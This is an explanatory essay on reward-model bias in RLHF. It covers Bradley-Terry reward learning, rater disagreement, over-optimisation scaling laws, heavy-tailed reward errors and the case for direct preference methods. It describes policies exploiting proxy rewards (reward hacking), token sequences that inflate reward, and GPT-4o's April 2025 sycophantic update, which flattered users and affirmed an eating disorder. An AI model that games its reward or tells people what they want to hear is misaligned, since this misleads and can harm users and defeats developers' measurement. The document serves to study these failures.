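# Reward-model bias and the case for fine-tuning language models without a learned reward model

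## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons and why it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text, so that it gives answers people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

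The reward model is only an estimate of people's preferences, and later training favours whatever answers it scores highly. If it overrates long answers, the finished language model writes long answers. A systematic error like this is called reward-model bias. Since 2023 researchers have developed methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and some of them present this as a way to remove the bias. Whether it does depends on where the errors come from.

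### The steps of RLHF

Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended the method to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to instructions in general. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. InstructGPT's figures are old, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same sequence of steps as standard.

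Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference model in later training. The language model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model and is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

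Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one.

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. What links that number to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance of one response winning depend only on the gap between the two scores:

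P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A pair that the network ranks correctly by a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes have the most influence on how training corrects the network. The formula uses only gaps, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but never its absolute level.

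The last step needs no new labels. The policy generates responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses that score well. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, bounded steps. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference)

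The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Beta sets how strong the penalty is. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

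The procedure passed the test its developers set. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What the optimum looks like

The maximisation has an exact solution:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y a response. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward. For any two responses, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds times exp((r(A) − r(B)) / beta). PPO reaches this optimum only approximately, but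 training aims at it, and it depends on the learned reward, including that reward's errors.

### Errors already in the labels

A reward model that reproduced its labels perfectly would also reproduce their flaws. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to reward epistemic humility, which may have led labellers to favour hedged answers and the reward model to generalise from those choices. The instructions also put helpfulness first when labellers produced training data, but the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared about those most.

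This is label bias, which had already appeared in earlier work. Labellers in the 2019 project liked summaries that copied from the source text, and the resulting model copied heavily. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 46% of the time. More labels from the same people would not have helped, and neither would testing the model with them. The researchers acknowledged in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that success in such a test shows that the model fits the labellers' judgements well, but not whether those judgements capture what matters.

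### One score for raters who disagree

Labels can conflict without any of them being mistaken. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. A reward model represents all of these people's preferences with a single number for each response.

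*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, makes an answer 10 units more useful to each low-income user and 1 unit less useful to each high-income user, who must read past it. Averaged over all users, mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if every user compares the two answers and always chooses the one more useful to them, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of the comparisons. To reproduce that win rate, a Bradley-Terry model must score omission higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

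So even with unlimited honest labels, the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order by average benefit. The labels would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 units to the minority instead of 10.

With more than two responses, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. Where the loss is at its minimum, the win rate that the scores predict for a response, averaged over its opponents, must equal its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the two orders match. This proof assumes unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rule rewards broad acceptability and marks down answers that some people love and others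 hate. The rule also depends on which alternatives are in the pool, so adding several paraphrases of one answer can shift the scores of the others even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Whether the Borda ranking counts as an error depends on the goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a rule that gave full weight to the intensity of preferences would favor whoever holds the most extreme ones, which could also be dangerous. But some patterns of disagreement fit no set of scores. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a tie for every pair.

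*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the loss to people as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case bounds in terms of a number η, which is larger the more reliably raters choose the response they like better. For large η and no KL penalty, the worst-case loss from reward learning is at least about η and at most on the order of η². No rule that uses a single comparison from each rater can guarantee a loss below about η/2. More reliable raters make the loss worse because mistakes carry information about how much raters care. Raters who often choose the response they like less care little about the difference, but if they never do so, their choices don't show how much they care. Part of the loss therefore comes from the comparisons themselves and would remain under any training method that relied on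 them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get harmful answers from a model. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both. They also trained a model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that spread reduced the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Much of the error therefore came from combining two standards into a single score.

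In theory, a reward model should give two responses nearly equal scores when annotators are evenly split between them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models often scored contested pairs about as far apart as pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. InstructGPT's developers could hardly have checked for this, because they had most comparisons labelled only once to save money.

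### Limited data and misleading features

That last result is partly a fitting error, which arises when a network generalises from a limited set of labels. Stiennon and colleagues attributed theirs to the reward model's limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it learned from, which covered a fairly narrow range of summaries. Each doubling of the comparisons added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added just over three points.

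A reward model's overall accuracy does not show whether its mistakes lean in a particular direction. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues tested for bias by asking people to make small edits that improved a summary. Their reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. When the edits made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for the judges. Longer summaries are often better in the training data, and the model had learned to reward length itself.

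*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) names spurious correlations as one of two basic limitations of the standard design, along with its single, overconfident score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get this pair wrong. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

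### Responses unlike any in the data

All the accuracy figures so far come from responses similar to the training data. As policy optimisation proceeds, however, the policy produces different responses, and the reward model must score kinds of text that no labeller compared. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error decision-dependent, because the optimisation determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

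A reward model can be wrong when its preference data lack coverage, meaning that the pairs don't include the kinds of response the policy may come to produce. Developers can improve coverage by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe this process, but most of their comparisons came from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The data can also lack coverage of some kinds of prompt. InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, and its developers thought this was because the training set contained few such questions.

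### How optimisation enlarges an error

Suppose a padded answer and a concise one are equally good, but the reward model overrates the padded one by 0.5. It then predicts that people would choose the padded answer 62% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. This is a modest prediction error, but the formula for the optimal policy divides it by beta and then exponentiates it. At beta = 1, this multiplies the odds of the padded answer by exp(0.5), about 1.6. At beta = 0.1, it multiplies them by exp(5), about 148. If the reference model wrote one padded answer for every hundred concise ones, this second policy would write padded answers about 60% of the time.

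The same error can reverse a real difference. Suppose the concise answer is better by 0.3. With a correct reward and beta = 0.1, training would cut the odds of the padded answer to a twentieth of their starting value. With the overrating of 0.5, training raises those odds about sevenfold. The Pell Grant example works the same way. Suppose the reference model gives either answer equally often. At beta = 1, the trained policy omits the grant 80% of the time, which at least matches the split among users. At beta = 0.1, the odds in favour of omission are about a million to one.

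*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a general version of the argument, treating the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. It shows that both parts are divided by beta in the exponent, so strengthening the penalty by raising beta weakens them by the same factor. This is one form of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is harmless only if it is the same for every response to a prompt, because it then cancels when Z rescales the probabilities.

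### Three motives for dropping the reward model

Another reason to do without a reward model, besides bias, is that RLHF takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning stage of their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. PPO needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training and runs several large networks at once. RLHF still takes far less compute than pretraining. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. RLHF training can also be unstable, and Liu and colleagues warn that the setting of the KL penalty can materially change how the final model behaves.

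*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss and no explicit reward model. The paper justified the method by the complexity, instability and computing demands of fine-tuning with a learned reward model. Later accounts give prominence to reward-model bias. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) opens its case for DPO with the damage that a poorly trained reward model can do. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists exploitable flaws in the reward model alongside instability and heavy computation. The problems that *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) sets out to solve include reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure.

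The eight cases that follow test the argument from bias. Savings in computing time and smoother training are irrelevant to that argument. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give a partial answer in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*: dropping the reward model removes the error of generalising from limited data to new responses, but still reduces people's choices to a single score. Experiments can test the first claim, while the second follows from the mathematics.

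## Optimising against a known gold reward

Measuring the harm that a reward model's errors do requires a standard of true quality. Human judgements are an expensive standard, because detecting small changes in quality at many points in training takes a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using another reward model in place of people.

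The researchers took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of responses to each prompt, and the researchers always labelled the response with the higher gold reward "preferred". They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The score from one of these models is the proxy reward. They then optimised a policy against the proxy reward and tracked the gold reward, which the policy never trained on.

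The design excludes label bias and disagreement, because every label is correct by definition and comes from one consistent source. Any damage must come from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold reward from a limited set of comparisons. Dropping the reward model might remove this kind of error.

As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

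### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The experiment used PPO and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model never changes, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, which counts as a policy. A larger n means more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues put both methods on one scale by using the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference model, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an April 2022 blog post, explains why this is a reasonable measure. If someone samples responses until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence of the result is minus the log of that set's probability. Picking the best of n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of responses, so its KL divergence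 should be roughly log n.

The exact figure follows from a short calculation. Rank the reference model's possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies the reference model's probability for a response of rank u. KL divergence is the average log of that factor over the selected responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so

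KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The calculation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula is an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For long answers that probability is usually tiny, so the formula is close unless n is enormous. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of rewards and gave conditions under which the formula is exact.

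### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the reference model's average gold reward to zero. The gold reward then closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

PPO: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the reference model, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself.

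Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For PPO, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so d = exp(a/b − 1).

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

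With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It would fall back to its starting level only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak in practice, but hardly anyone could draw enough samples to lose the whole gain. PPO can reach much larger KL divergences. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI had typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

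These laws describe averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold reward can change erratically as the number of samples grows. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

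PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more before gold reward began to fall. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with log n. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

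### Larger proxies, more labels and larger policies

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a could be held constant across proxy sizes, and only b fell as the proxy grew. The formula for the PPO peak has b inside an exponential, so small reductions in b matter a lot. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

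More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't make up for the shortage. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times brought it to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons stand up equally well to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. They found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

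A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two policy sizes, both small by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about current models.

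### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

The experiments above used PPO with the usual KL penalty set to zero. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have had the same effect on gold reward.

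They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak but can't raise it. Outside a synthetic experiment, developers also have to decide where to stop without a gold reward to measure against.

Fresh labels may do better. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new proxy on new comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

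d(a − b log d + b log k)

The new labels add b × d × log k to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their PPO law but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. Under this formula, the new labels do not reduce the loss already reflected in the coefficient a.

### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, so the team will probably be better than one drawn at random, but the tallest candidates won't be as good as their height suggests.

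For a reward model, let the proxy reward be the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Measure both from their averages. The expected gold reward of a response with a given proxy reward is then

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

The fraction of a proxy-reward gain that is real equals the slope of an ordinary regression of gold reward on proxy reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy scores, on average, 1 point above average on the gold reward. If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, the fraction is three quarters.

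The fraction stays above zero however large the noise, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Regressional Goodhart makes the gain smaller than it appears but cannot turn it into a loss. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that another effect was also involved.

Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the *b* term comes from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy outside the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. This is the coverage problem described earlier. If a reward model has learned to reward length, for example, the policy produces answers longer than any in the data, and past some length the extra words add nothing or do harm. Gao and colleagues link regressional Goodhart to the gap between *a* and the proxy's early slope.

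Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind. The models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, and the researchers warned that their laws might not hold for models that are.

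Optimising against an imperfect proxy can produce patterns other than a rise and fall in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that, like best-of-n, optimise outputs after training. In that analysis, true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on whether the proxy's errors favour the same responses that optimisation selects.

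### Rare but enormous errors

The size of the largest errors matters as well. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model and no gain in true quality.

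Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise picks a response overrated by more than 1,000. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. If it instead picks responses overrated by more than a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the proxy reward rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the errors were light-tailed, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, either policy would raise the average proxy reward by about 10, with a divergence of about 10 nats.

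A KL penalty is weak against heavy-tailed errors because it weights the log of each change in probability by how often the policy gives the response. If the policy gives an absurd response very rarely, that response adds very little to the penalty, however much the policy has raised its probability. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would grow.

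Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering beta makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without bound. The result requires independence, and errors that only average zero at every level of quality are not enough. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores will then go to middling answers with large positive errors.

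*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise shows that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal is critical. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text and, for one of them, responses from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so more extreme errors could exist. But if reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors don't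 explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also make an answer worse.

Developers can guard against heavy tails by capping the reward or by replacing KL divergence with a measure that penalises large changes in probability more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which raises the probability ratios to a power before averaging them. In the example above, the order-2 version is 11.5 nats for the policy that exploits errors above 1,000 and 18.4 nats for the one that exploits errors above a million, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence keeps the attainable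 proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold rewards better aligned than a KL penalty did, both with artificially heavy tails and with attacks that used particular tokens to inflate the reward.

### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for it in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has labels for M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come up. The reference model also chooses among suitable responses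 without knowing their rewards. If the new policy's KL divergence from it is at most K, then

gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit set by K comes from a standard inequality, which says that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the reference model's average, for any positive t. Under the reference model, the log of the average of exp(f) is at most t²σ²/2, because the rewards are normal. Dividing by t limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh had already shown that this square-root limit holds for any alignment algorithm when the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

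The data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about responses outside the data, so choosing one of them yields no expected gain. The policy therefore can't do better, on average, than the best of the suitable responses in the data, or zero if none is above average. Bounding the expected maximum in the same way gives an upper bound of log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and minimising over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

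With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, a prompt has on average at most 600 suitable responses in the data. Log 601 is about 6.4 nats, so the gain can't exceed about 3.6σ. Moving further than 6.4 nats from the reference model (about the distance best-of-n reaches with 1,600 samples) doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.2σ, and doubling it from 3.6σ would take about 65 trillion comparisons. The value of p is illustrative, since Aouad and colleagues did not estimate it for real prompts.

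They also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same general form, with the square root of M in place of M inside the logarithm. This guarantee applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which for p = 0.001 requires at least 8 million comparisons. In this example, then, 3.6σ is an upper bound with no guarantee that it can be reached.

#### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

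Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak grows with M in an updated version of the 2022 experiment. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data covered 1,000 prompts, with 600 responses and 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

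With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²). For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. With noisy labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of the preferences, R² fell to about 95 or 96%.

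These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for the exact curve. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as one in √(log M) without label noise, at 99.0%, and slightly better with it. The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The experiments did not use human labels or train a policy.

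#### Policies trained directly on the comparisons

The upper bound holds with or without a reward model. Aouad and colleagues let the policy use the comparisons in any way, so under their assumptions the same bound applies to PPO with an explicit reward model and to DPO, which trains on the pairs directly. Removing the reward model adds no information to the labels. A direct method could still come closer to the bound than RLHF does, or lose less quality after its peak, because the bound limits only the best attainable result. In practice, direct methods also over-optimise, and researchers have fitted the PPO law of Gao and colleagues to them.

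The ceiling depends on several simplifying assumptions. The model treats rewards as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real networks learn features, such as accuracy or clarity, that carry over to answers nobody compared, which could let them beat the bound for a given p. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. Real rewards also need not be normally distributed, and on the four test prompts they examined, the gold rewards were skewed towards low values. The model also assumes that developers choose every pair in advance, so it does not cover online training, in which they collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses. It leaves out label bias too, because the labels come from the gold reward with at most random noise.

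## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Label bias, which the experiments with gold rewards excluded, probably contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. An update caused GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse what they told it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and traced the problem partly to a reward based on users' ratings.

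### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more technical detail. OpenAI trained GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations.

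Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used thumbs data as an additional reward, and thought using that data at all was risky.

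Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because users had reacted well.

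OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees later gave a different account in a New York Times investigation, syndicated in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

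OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The restored March version also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, so the update had probably worsened an existing tendency.

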